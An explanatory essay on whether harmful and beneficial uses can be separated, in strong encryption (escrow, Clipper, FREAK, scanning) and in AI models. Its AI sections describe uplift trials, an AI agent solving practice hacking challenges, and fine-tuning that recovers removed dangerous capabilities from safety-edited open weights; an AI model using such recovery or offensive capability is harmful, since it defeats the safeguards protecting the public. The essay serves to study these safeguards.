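# Separating harm from benefit in strong encryption and in AI models

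## Encryption, AI models and what it means to separate harm from benefit

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and hospitals depend on it, and so do people who plan crimes on their phones. Large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to raise a similar problem, because a model that can explain to a student how viruses copy themselves can also explain it to someone who wants a weapon. In both cases, people have looked for a way to prevent the harmful uses and keep the useful ones. Most cryptographers think this is impossible for encryption, and have held that view through disputes with governments since the 1990s. The question is newer for AI models, and answering much of it will take experiments.

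### What encryption does

NIST, the US standards agency, defines encryption in its glossary as changing plaintext into ciphertext using an algorithm and a key. Plaintext is the readable message, ciphertext looks like noise, and the key is a long secret number. Decryption reverses the process. The algorithm is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key.

Strong encryption is practically impossible to break without the key, mostly because there are too many possible keys to try. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Unless the algorithm has a flaw that offers a shortcut, stealing the key is easier than guessing it.

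Who can read an encrypted message depends on who holds the key. With many services, the company holds it, so messages are encrypted on the way to the company's servers but the company can read them there. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys on the devices of the people talking. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a working draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, specifies that only the sender and the intended recipients can read the plaintext, so a system fails the test if any machine in between can decrypt it. The draft also calls for forward secrecy, which means that a thief who breaks into a phone today still cannot decrypt messages captured last month, usually because the app has destroyed the old keys. End-to-end encryption protects metadata much less. The servers still need information about which accounts are in contact, and the company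 can see when a message was sent and how large it was.

Authorities have asked for exceptional access, a built-in way to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Knodel considers any such access, whatever it is called, a breach of what users expect from end-to-end encryption.

### How developers make and supply a model

A language model is a very large network of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other material. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands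 of specialised chips. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, nobody can open the file and delete the part on virology as an editor would cut a chapter.

Post-training comes next and is much cheaper. Its main tool is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some researchers have fine-tuned very capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers also reward answers that people like and penalise those they don't. During post-training, the model learns to hold a conversation and to decline certain requests. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, often with filters that check its inputs and outputs.

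A developer's control over misuse depends on how it supplies the model. Users reach a hosted model only through servers run by its developer or a cloud provider, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a weak safeguard for everyone at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and change them. Bengio and colleagues describe several steps between a fully private model and a fully open one. Some hosted models, for instance, let customers fine-tune them without giving them the weights. Publishing the weights differs from the other steps because nobody can undo it, since deleting them from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. There are still good reasons to publish. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and a small team can adapt one to a language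 that the large companies neglect.

### Dual-use capability and uplift

A dual-use capability is a skill or body of knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon, and knowledge of computer security can be used to protect a system or to break into it.

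To judge how dangerous a model with such a capability is, one needs to know its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools already available. A model could pass a virology exam and give no uplift if a search engine would have helped as much or if the hard part of the job is manual work.

Two biology trials from February 2026 show that how much chatbots help novices depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex experiments eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That estimate is imprecise (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and ten people did all the work on six of the eight sets.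 In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting a series of tasks that together model the making of a virus. Among those with access to chatbots, 5.2% completed the core of the series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

These results are compatible. Answering questions about cell culture takes different skills from keeping cells alive, and people with chatbots in the second trial did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range that includes both no improvement and a doubling. The trial is still by far the best evidence of its kind. The table of earlier trials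 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory studies, which had eight and ten participants.

In hacking, AI's abilities have changed faster than researchers could publish measurements of them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the UK government in which 157 people attempted three practice attacks, half of them with 2025 chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, against 5 points for people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues,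 2026), published a month later, describes a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, on instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. Nobody was defending the targets, and defenders can use the same agents, so this result doesn't measure real-world damage. But by spring 2026, a finding of little uplift from the previous autumn was no longer a good guide to what a novice could do.

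The baseline for comparison also changes. The AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan, on paper only, the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared the new model with another AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with a search engine. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, though the sample was small and one outlier strongly affected the results. Comparing a new model with an existing one is sensible when deciding whether to release it. But Bengio and colleagues point out that if each release adds only a little to the risk from the last one, every release can look acceptable while the total risk climbs.

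### A definition of separability

With these terms in place one can say fairly exactly what it would mean to separate harm from benefit. Take a model, *M*₀, and suppose that someone intervenes to make it safer, by whatever method. Call the result *M*. The intervention separates the harmful use from the useful ones if two conditions hold:

*U*(*M*₀) − *U*(*M*) ≤ ε

max *H*(*a*(*M*)) ≤ τ, over every attack *a* that costs no more than *B*

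*U* is performance on useful tasks, so the first line limits what legitimate users lose, and ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable loss. *H* is performance on the harmful task. An attack, *a*, is anything an adversary does to recover the harmful capability, from rewording a question to fine-tuning the weights, and *a*(*M*) is the model after the attack. *B* is the adversary's budget of data, computing power and skill. The "max" selects the most successful attack, rather than the average, because an adversary needs only one to work. τ (tau) is the highest level of harmful performance that people will tolerate. The two conditions adapt a criterion for edits to published weights from *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026).

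Each condition is trivial to meet alone, since leaving the model unchanged satisfies the first and deleting it satisfies the second. The interesting problem is meeting both, and that depends heavily on how one sets τ and ε. A natural choice for τ is what the same person could do without the model, since at that level the uplift is zero. ε is harder to set because an average can hide large losses for some users. An intervention that reduces a model's usefulness by 1% across all users may reduce it by half for virologists.

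The budget, though, is what people most often leave out. Suppose novices score 10 on some harmful task with the internet alone and 40 with a model, and that τ is 12. A developer edits the model, and novices now score 11. So far the edit passes. Then somebody fine-tunes the edited model on a hundred examples and the score goes back up to 30. Nothing about the edit has changed; it separates harm from benefit against a person who can only type questions, and fails to against a person with a hundred examples and the weights. (The invented numbers are not far-fetched: Proud and Fram had edits that gave back at least half of the lost skill after eight.)

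At the other extreme, no intervention passes, because an adversary with enough money can train a model from scratch, whatever anyone has done to *M*. Whether a harm is separable therefore depends on the adversary's budget, and separability comes in degrees. One can compare two safeguards by how large *B* must be before harmful performance exceeds τ. When the adversary holds the weights, this quantity is the safeguard's tamper resistance. A safeguard that stops a lone amateur but not a government laboratory could still be well worth having.

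Testers can measure only part of this, because they report the most successful attack they tried, and a better one may exist that needs no more resources. When a safeguard survives its tests, its margin of safety is therefore unknown, and testers should state what resources they gave the attacker. Roland and colleagues, for example, gave their simulated adversary about half a million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), called this a limited adversary, and said that one with more resources should be expected to recover part of what they had removed.

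### Where a split can be attempted

Suppose a security engineer and a thief each ask a model to find the flaws in the same server software. The engineer wants to repair them. The model's developer might try at four points to help the engineer and not the thief, or at least to limit what the thief gets.

One place to try to separate harm from benefit in an AI model is the request. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, and filters block suspicious questions or answers. Both depend on what the user types, and an engineer and a thief may type the same thing.

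A developer can instead use structured access, which gives people different capabilities of a hosted model according to who they are and what they need. The engineer, for example, might get the full answer after proving where they work. This bases the restriction on the user, where the moral difference lies, but it requires someone to check credentials and a server to enforce the result. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without being checked.

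The remaining two places are inside the model. Unlearning edits a trained model to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model never acquires the skill. Either could in principle still work after the weights are published, since there would be less in them to recover. But the engineer would lose the same capabilities as the thief. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for the engineer, but as Roland and colleagues observe, each further combination of capabilities requires training another model, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Someone also has to decide what to leave out. Bengio and colleagues note that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, which makes it hard to filter a large part of the internet.

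Exceptional access is also an intervention, so the same two conditions can be applied to it. The privacy that ordinary users give up would count towards ε, and a criminal who installs a different app would use only a little of *B*. It seems impossible to separate harm from benefit in strong encryption, but it may be partly possible in AI models, against some adversaries and with some drawbacks.

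## Why strong encryption protects criminals and everyone else alike

End-to-end encryption gives confidentiality to anyone who uses it, including criminals (*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, 2024). Part of the reason is mathematical, and no law can change that part. But a key for the police is mathematically possible, and the case against one also depends on judgements about engineering, foreign governments and the habits of criminals, which people can reasonably dispute.

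### What a cipher computes

Computers store text as bits, which are ones and zeros. The letter B, for instance, is 01000010. A simple cipher takes an equally long string of key bits, say 11010110, and flips the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. The result is 10010100. The recipient, who has the same key, flips the same bits back and gets B.

A cipher applies the same procedure to "Bring the insulin" and "Bring the gun", because its only inputs are the message and the key. A designer could add a third input in which users declare their purpose, but criminals would lie about theirs.

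This cipher needs a key as long as everything the two people will ever write to each other. Practical ciphers stretch a short key instead. Oregon State University's *Security against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, a chapter of Mike Rosulek's textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, gives a standard construction. For each message *m*, the sender's device picks a fresh random number *r* and feeds it, with the key *k*, into a scrambling function *F*. The output determines which bits of the message to flip (⊕ stands for the flipping):

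ciphertext = (*r*, *F*(*k*, *r*) ⊕ *m*)

The device sends *r* openly, since nobody can work out the flips from it without *k*.

*F* isn't secret either. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher must stay secure even if an enemy learns how it works, and according to *On Cryptographic Backdoors*, most cryptographers still treat this as a basic requirement. Publishing a design lets experts look for flaws before people rely on it, but it also lets criminals use the same cipher as banks.

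### Why ciphertext allows no exception by purpose

Perhaps the police could do without the key and just pick out the suspicious messages. The modern definition of a secure cipher excludes this. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed a scheme in which someone who knows the algorithm and sees the ciphertext can learn nothing about the message. Cryptographers now express the idea as a game. An adversary picks two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁. A referee encrypts one of them, without revealing which, and hands over the ciphertext. The adversary may ask for encryptions of any messages they like under the same key, and then has to name the one that the referee chose. Their advantage is

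| Pr(adversary says *m*₁ when it was *m*₁) − Pr(adversary says *m*₁ when it was *m*₀) |

Advantage ranges from 0, for someone who guesses at random, to 1, for someone who is always right. The ciphertexts are indistinguishable if no adversary with feasible resources has more than a negligible advantage. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2017) suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit on what is feasible. Informally, an advantage is negligible if it is so small that it may as well be zero. Formally, it must eventually fall below 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c* as the key length *n* grows.

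Suppose a detector could flag criminal messages from the ciphertext alone, even if only slightly better than chance. It might flag an encrypted bomb plot 51% of the time and an encrypted dinner invitation of the same length 49% of the time. An adversary could play the game with those two messages, answer according to the detector's output, and gain an advantage of 0.02. That is far from negligible, so the cipher would be insecure. No such detector can therefore exist for a secure cipher, and more research won't produce one.

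The Oregon State University chapter gives the same proof for the last bit of a message. Anyone who could guess that bit with probability ½ + ε would have an advantage of at least 2ε in the game, so ε must be negligible. The same argument applies to any other partial information, such as the language of the message or whether it is all in capitals. A secure cipher must even hide whether someone has sent the same message twice, so the construction above needs a new *r* each time.

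The result assumes that the output of *F* looks random to anyone without the key. It doesn't apply to software that inspects a message on the phone before encrypting it, or to a person who has the key. So for the authorities to read criminals' messages, somebody has to give them either the plaintext or a key.

### What exceptional access adds

The usual proposal is key escrow, in which a third party keeps the means to unlock people's messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, explain how it could work. The sender's device makes up a session key, a temporary key for one exchange, and encrypts the message with it. The device then has to get the session key to the recipient, Bob. It can lock the session key with Bob's public key, which anyone may use for locking but which only Bob's private key can undo. Under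 escrow, the device also locks a second copy with the public key of an escrow agent, and three things travel together:

message locked with the session key + session key locked for Bob + session key locked for the agent

Police who intercept the package ask the agent to unlock the agent's copy, and then read the message. Bob can still decrypt the message, but there is now a second way to do so that he doesn't control. *Man-in-the-Middle Proof-of-Concept via Krontiris' Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman Over COSE (EDHOC) in C* (2025) describes escrow as still the most common approach to lawful interception. It also describes escrow as essentially incompatible with end-to-end protection, which is in line with Knodel's view.

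Escrow leaves the cipher as strong as before against anyone without a key. But the escrow agent's private key works for whoever holds it, with or without a warrant.

Key escrow for governments differs in more than scale from the spare keys many companies keep to their own files. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report by many of the same experts, explains why. Governments wanted access to live communications as well as stored data, without the user's knowledge and within two hours at any time of day. A company that only fears losing its files can keep the spare key in a bank's safe deposit box, but an escrow agent can't do that because it has to answer police requests at any hour.

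Messaging apps have gone in the opposite direction, towards forward secrecy. Billions of people exchange messages every day under the Signal Protocol, and *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) compares its method to a ratchet, a gear that turns only one way. The app puts its current key through a one-way function to get the next key, then deletes the old one. A thief who steals today's key can't run the function backwards to get yesterday's. They could run it forwards, so the two phones regularly mix in a new secret, which they agree on without sending it, and the thief can't work out the keys that follow. Under Signal's *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, every message has its own key, which the app can delete after use.

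Even a short delay in using and deleting secrets makes a break-in more damaging. While designing the latest version of their protocol, Signal's engineers simulated phones that prepared several future secrets at once. New keys came into use faster, but a single break-in exposed more messages because the phones were storing secrets they hadn't used yet. An escrow agent would have to store the means of reading messages for as long as the police might want to read them.

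Suppose a service has a million users who each send a thousand messages, and one session key covers a conversation of 20 messages. With forward secrecy, a thief who steals one session key can read 20 messages. If the service also encrypts every session key so that a single escrow agent can unlock it, a thief who has recorded the traffic and steals the agent's private key can read a billion messages, as many as they could read by stealing 50 million session keys. Dividing the users equally among a thousand agents would limit each theft to a million messages, but there would be a thousand keys to steal. If each was as likely to leak as the single key, the expected loss would be the same.

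### The problems in "Keys Under Doormats"

In 2015, Abelson and colleagues raised three kinds of technical objection to exceptional access, one of which was that it would reverse good practice. They concluded that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy, because the escrow agent's key can decrypt old messages long after the users' devices have destroyed their own keys. Escrow also undermines authenticated encryption, which uses a single key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An agent who has that key can forge messages as well as read them. Designers could go back to using separate keys for the two jobs, as in the 1990s, but that would double the computation and create more chances for mistakes.

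They also objected to the added complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build and test the new features, and testing would be harder because the police would use the features in secret. Encryption is easy to get wrong even without them. Researchers took 17 years to notice a flaw in a famous protocol from 1978. More recently, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy, two in the main implementation and one in the specification, although the protocol had been public since 2013. Signal's developers have fixed all three.

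That finding also helps supporters of access. The analysis was largely automatic, and it also proved that the protocol has strong security properties. Similar tools could check an escrow protocol, so the complexity objection is probably somewhat weaker than it was in 2015. It still has some force because the protocol is only part of the system, and a proof about the protocol doesn't stop a clerk from accepting a forged request. In a talk also titled *Keys Under Doormats*, Bellovin, one of the 2015 group, points out that someone must also decide which agencies may ask for access, check that each request is genuine, and guard the credentials agencies use to make requests.

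The remaining objection was that exceptional access creates concentrated targets, because whoever holds the keys, whether the company, the police or a third party, becomes worth attacking. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline, or split them among several people who have to cooperate, but the police want answers too quickly for that. Abelson and colleagues had already warned in 1998 that the key holder's own staff might also misuse the keys because of greed, ideology or blackmail.

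### The argument, premise by premise

The full argument that harm and benefit are inseparable in encryption goes roughly like this:

1. A cipher protects whoever holds the key, whatever they use it for.
2. Without a key, nobody can tell from the ciphertext which messages are criminal.
3. To read criminals' messages, the authorities therefore need a second route to the plaintext, and it has to cover everyone, since nobody knows in advance who will commit a crime.
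4. The second route works for anyone who gets control of it.
5. Sooner or later, someone unauthorised will get control of it.
6. Once one state has this access, others will demand it, including states that use it against dissidents.
7. Criminals can switch to software without a second route.

It follows that exceptional access takes protection from ordinary users and leaves it with the criminals who take the most trouble.

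Mathematics supports the claims that a cipher works regardless of purpose, that nobody can sort ciphertexts without a key, and that a decryption key works for any holder. These claims depend on ciphers being as strong as they seem, and their record is good. Bellovin notes that even DES, almost 45 years old at the time of the talk, had resisted every reasonable attack except trying all the keys, a weakness known from the start. The need for police access to cover everyone is partly practical, since it arises if the police want to read messages from before anyone came under suspicion. A warrant to hack one suspect's phone requires no change to anyone else's.

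The argument depends heavily on the engineering judgement that keys leak. If an agent could keep a key perfectly safe for decades and use it only under warrant, ordinary users would lose very little, and exceptional access would separate harm from benefit rather well. Nobody has proved this impossible. Companies manage something like it with their employees' laptops, and even the 1998 report acknowledged that a small key recovery system isn't difficult to build. It is doubtful whether anyone could do it for the whole world's messages, with thousands of police agencies entitled to request access.

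The premise that other states would also demand access is a political prediction. When Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015, the British government was promising a law that would bind foreign companies too, and China had hinted at a similar demand. Giving each country its own key doesn't solve the problem. An FBI key in every phone sold in America wouldn't open a phone that a visitor brings in, and if border guards installed keys on arrival, Americans abroad would have to hand their phones to foreign guards. It seems safe to predict that other governments would ask for access, but companies can refuse, or leave a market, as Google has done.

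Criminals could switch to encryption without exceptional access, since the algorithms are public, but it is less clear how many would. *Seldom* (2024), a paper on anonymous browsing, finds no obvious reason for people with criminal intent to adopt an escrowed system. Yet *On Cryptographic Backdoors*, which strongly opposes exceptional access, concedes that most people, including criminals, don't know how to use cryptography well enough to resist a determined police force. Many would presumably keep using whatever came with their phone. The police would catch some of them, so it goes too far to call exceptional access useless.

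### Whether a small risk is worth taking

The best reply to the cryptographers accepts that lawful access carries a risk but denies that this settles the question. William Barr, then US Attorney General, made this reply in a July 2019 speech. He argued that in cybersecurity "we do not deal in absolute guarantees but in relative risks". Every system has some residual risk, and technologists accept this when they suggest that the police exploit flaws in existing products. PBS's *U.S. attorney general says encryption on digital devices creates security risk* (2019) quotes Barr as saying of lawful access, "It can be, and it must be." An article on Lawfare found nothing new in the speech's other arguments but asked readers to read the passage on residual risk twice. Schneier on Security's *Attorney General William Barr on Encryption Policy* (2019) took the speech as an admission that backdoors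 reduce security. It was, and the admission strengthened Barr's argument because he no longer needed a perfectly safe key, only one that does more good than harm.

If the escrow key for the million users has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in any year, the expected loss is a million messages a year. Someone who believed the key would help the police prevent several murders a year could reasonably accept that loss.

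In 2018 the software designer Ray Ozzie proposed CLEAR, a system for unlocking phones. Dark Reading's *Risky Business*, a hostile review, describes its aim as giving police access without significantly increasing the risk to billions of users. Ozzie reasoned that phone makers already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, and could guard unlocking keys the same way. Bellovin replies that a company uses its signing keys perhaps tens of times a year but would need the unlocking keys tens of times a day or more, leaving less time to examine each request. Tromer (2018), in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol*, showed that a criminal could exploit the design to get into a victim's phone. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, described its other limitations.

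A more promising idea is to make every use of the access slow or expensive. In *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), the police would need approval from a set of custodians and then have to find, in person, people who can help unlock the device. This would make it impractical to unlock phones in bulk. The designers don't expect the police to prefer it to ordinary escrow, though, and it gives up the speed that governments have asked for. Other schemes make each message expensive to open. At $1,000 of computing per message, opening a billion would cost a trillion dollars, but a foreign intelligence service could still pay for the few thousand it most wanted to read. *Seldom* similarly criticizes one such scheme because it limits how fast anyone can open messages but doesn't reserve that access for law enforcement.

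Cryptographers' more general answer to Barr is that nobody knows the one-in-a-thousand figure. Bellovin says that even if the designers got everything right, they couldn't be sure that they had. The probability also depends on the number of users, because a foreign state has reason to put far more effort into getting a key that opens a billion messages than one that opens 20. The losses would include security as well as privacy. People use their phones to prove their identity to banks and other services, so a way into the phone may be a way into those too.

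Bellovin recommends police hacking as an alternative to legally requiring companies to provide access. Barr is right that hacking relies on flaws that endanger everyone until somebody repairs them. But those flaws already exist, while a legal duty to provide access would add another and forbid the company to repair it.

Bellovin also believes that the crimes strong encryption prevents outweigh the few it stops the police from solving. That may well be true, but he gives no figures for either in the talk. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues left policymakers and the market to weigh the two, and said that advocates of access had to show that the benefits were larger. That still seems right, and anyone who calls the risk small should say how small and give evidence. Some evidence already exists from governments' experience with the Clipper chip and its built-in government key, weaker ciphers required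 for export, and wiretapping systems that intruders took over.

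## Attempts to give the police a separate way in

The Clipper chip was the first large attempt to give the public strong encryption while still letting the police decrypt messages. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as an encryption chip for telephones. Blaze's retrospective, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes it as a drop-in replacement for chips that used DES, the standard cipher of the time. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, whose 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key.

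Clipper was supposed to separate harm from benefit by controlling who held the keys. Each chip had a permanent unit key, and the government divided a copy of it between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. Before two chips could exchange encrypted speech, they had to exchange Law Enforcement Access Fields, or LEAFs. Each LEAF contained the session key for that call, encrypted with the sending chip's unit key. Police with a warrant could record the call, get both halves of the unit key from the agencies, and decrypt the session key.

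NIST (1994) argued that most Americans who used telephones and fax machines had minimal privacy, and that Clipper would give them very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. Companies and private citizens were free not to use it. This was a reasonable offer to people whose calls had no encryption, which was nearly everyone.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, then found a way to use the cipher without the escrow, which Blaze (1994) described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The LEAF held a 32-bit serial number, the locked session key and a 16-bit checksum, according to *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), a mailing-list summary that Bellovin signed with his initials. The receiving chip would not work without a valid LEAF, but it tested validity only by the checksum. With a 16-bit checksum, about one random LEAF in 65,536 would pass. Blaze's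 prototype card took roughly 40 minutes on average to find one. The call then went through with a LEAF that the police could not use.

A 32-bit checksum would have fixed this, because the same search would then have taken about five years. But the mailing-list summary also mentions a simpler evasion that no checksum prevents, in which two people both alter their equipment and talk only to each other. Clipper sold badly outside the government, which abandoned it within a few years. Since nobody is known to have stolen its keys, Clipper is only weak evidence that escrow keys leak, though it is better evidence that people who want to avoid escrow can do so.

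### Weaker keys for foreigners

For much of the 1990s, the US classed strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigators investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad. They closed the case in 1996 without charges, and the government lifted most export restrictions on encryption in 2000.

In the meantime, companies could export software that used short keys. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that the authorities considered ciphers such as 512-bit RSA strong enough for everyday use, but that the US government could still break them. RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys to be equally secure, because there are faster ways to break them than trying every key. The policy was meant to give Americans full protection while giving foreigners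 enough to keep out thieves but not the NSA.

This assumed that the adversary's budget, *B* in the definition of separability, would be too small to break the encryption, and the assumption soon failed. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days on borrowed computers to break a message that Netscape's export browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key.

Browsers and websites also kept supporting the weak ciphers for years after the rules changed, although hardly anyone had a reason to use them. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let someone between a browser and a website force both to use an export-grade key. By then, breaking such a key cost about $100 in rented computing. DigiCert (2015), a company that issues website certificates, reported that 36.7% of the sites browsers trusted were vulnerable, as were 9.5% of the million most popular sites.

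Logjam, published two months later, exploited the export version of a different method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two computers agree on a public prime number *p* and a public base *g*. Each picks a secret number, *a* or *b*, and they send each other *g*ᵃ mod *p* and *g*ᵇ mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Both can then compute *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p* and use it as a key. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from *g*ᵃ mod *p* to *a*. That is very hard when *p* is large, but most of the work depends only on *p*, so an attacker can do that part once for a given *p* and reuse the result.

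In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report that after a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Of the million most popular sites, 8.4% of those with encrypted connections were vulnerable, and 82% of vulnerable servers shared a single prime, so a week of computation was enough to break connections to about 7% of those sites.

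These percentages measure how many sites would have accepted a weak key, not how many people were harmed. An attacker also needed control of part of the network and, for FREAK, a victim whose browser had the flaw. Engineers are partly to blame, because no law made them keep the old code for fifteen years. But the code existed because of the export rules, and by 2015 it endangered Americans as much as anyone else.

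### Wiretaps that intruders used

Telephone networks test a different claim, that access meant for the police will stay with the police. Most networks can copy a suspect's calls at the switch, where the sound isn't encrypted. In the US, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to have this ability. Staff are supposed to turn on the copying only when they receive a valid legal order.

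*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to tap the phones of more than 100 people, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. A routine upgrade had installed these functions, but Vodafone hadn't bought the companion software that let staff manage wiretaps and see which were running. In the summer of 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, the intruders added hidden software to the switches and used the functions to copy calls to a set of prepaid phones. The tapping went on until March 2005, and investigators found it only because a fault in the hidden software had stopped some text messages from arriving.

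The American case is larger and less well understood. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several carriers and may have had access for months to the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the intruders had stolen call records, listened to a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign spy agency could use a list of the people the FBI is watching to learn which of its agents were under suspicion.

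The public doesn't know how much of the eavesdropping went through the wiretap systems. Intruders who control a carrier's network can do a lot of damage without using those systems, so it would be wrong to blame the 1994 law for the whole affair. The connection is much clearer in Athens, where the intruders used functions that the manufacturer had built for the police.

A supporter of exceptional access could point out that such systems have run in many countries for decades and few abuses on this scale are known. That is a fair point, and probably the best reply to the claim that keys always leak. But the intruders in Athens might have gone unnoticed for years if their software had worked, so there may be other abuses that no one has detected. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted apps, which would protect their conversations even from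 someone who controlled the network.

### Designs that limit the damage

Later proposals are designed to make the access less useful to outsiders who may get hold of it. In *Crypto Crumple Zones*, Wright and Varia (2018) propose that an app weaken each message's key by a carefully chosen amount, so that anyone could recover it, but only through a very expensive search. Anyone wanting to open messages would also face a large one-time cost before opening the first, which is meant to exclude everyone except governments.

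This approach is attractive because it has no escrow agent and no master key to steal. But a rich enough adversary could still pay to open messages. If recovering a key takes 2ᵏ guesses at a cost of *c* each, opening a message costs 2ᵏ × *c*, and *c* falls as computers improve. If *c* halves every two years, a message that costs $1,000 to open today will cost about $31 in ten years and $1 in twenty. Designers could strengthen the keys of new messages, but not those of messages that somebody has already recorded. Falling computing costs also made export-grade keys breakable by anyone.

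Ozzie's CLEAR, the phone-unlocking scheme in the previous section, relies on physical possession instead. The phone stores its own passcode, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Officers who have the phone and a warrant read out the encrypted passcode and send it to the manufacturer, which decrypts it. Unlocking the phone this way permanently freezes it, which preserves the evidence and ensures the owner will notice.

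This would limit the damage from a leak considerably. A thief who stole an ordinary escrow key could read recorded messages from anywhere, whereas a thief who stole the manufacturer's key would still need each victim's phone. Border guards or pickpockets who obtained the key could still unlock the phones they took. Tromer objected that officers can't be sure whose passcode a seized phone is displaying. A criminal could arrange for the police to seize a decoy that shows a victim's encrypted passcode, which the manufacturer would then decrypt. Engineers might be able to fix that flaw, but CLEAR still wouldn't let the police read live messages or data that a suspect had protected with a second layer of encryption inside the phone.

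### Scanning before encryption

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on the user's phone before they were uploaded to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo and compare it with the hashes of known child abuse images. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could look at the matching photos. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

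Supporters say matching known images finds serious crimes without weakening the cipher or exposing anyone else's photos. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, wrote in November 2025 that the method is effective, is already in use and preserves privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

Fourteen security experts, many of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, replied to such proposals in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that scanning every device amounts to bulk interception distributed across people's phones. Users can't inspect the list of forbidden images, and the same software would find a banned political cartoon if a government added it to the list. Offenders can alter their images to avoid a match, and other people can make harmless pictures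 that trigger one. Researchers had made such pictures for Apple's hash within weeks of the announcement. The scanner also gives intruders another piece of software to attack. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

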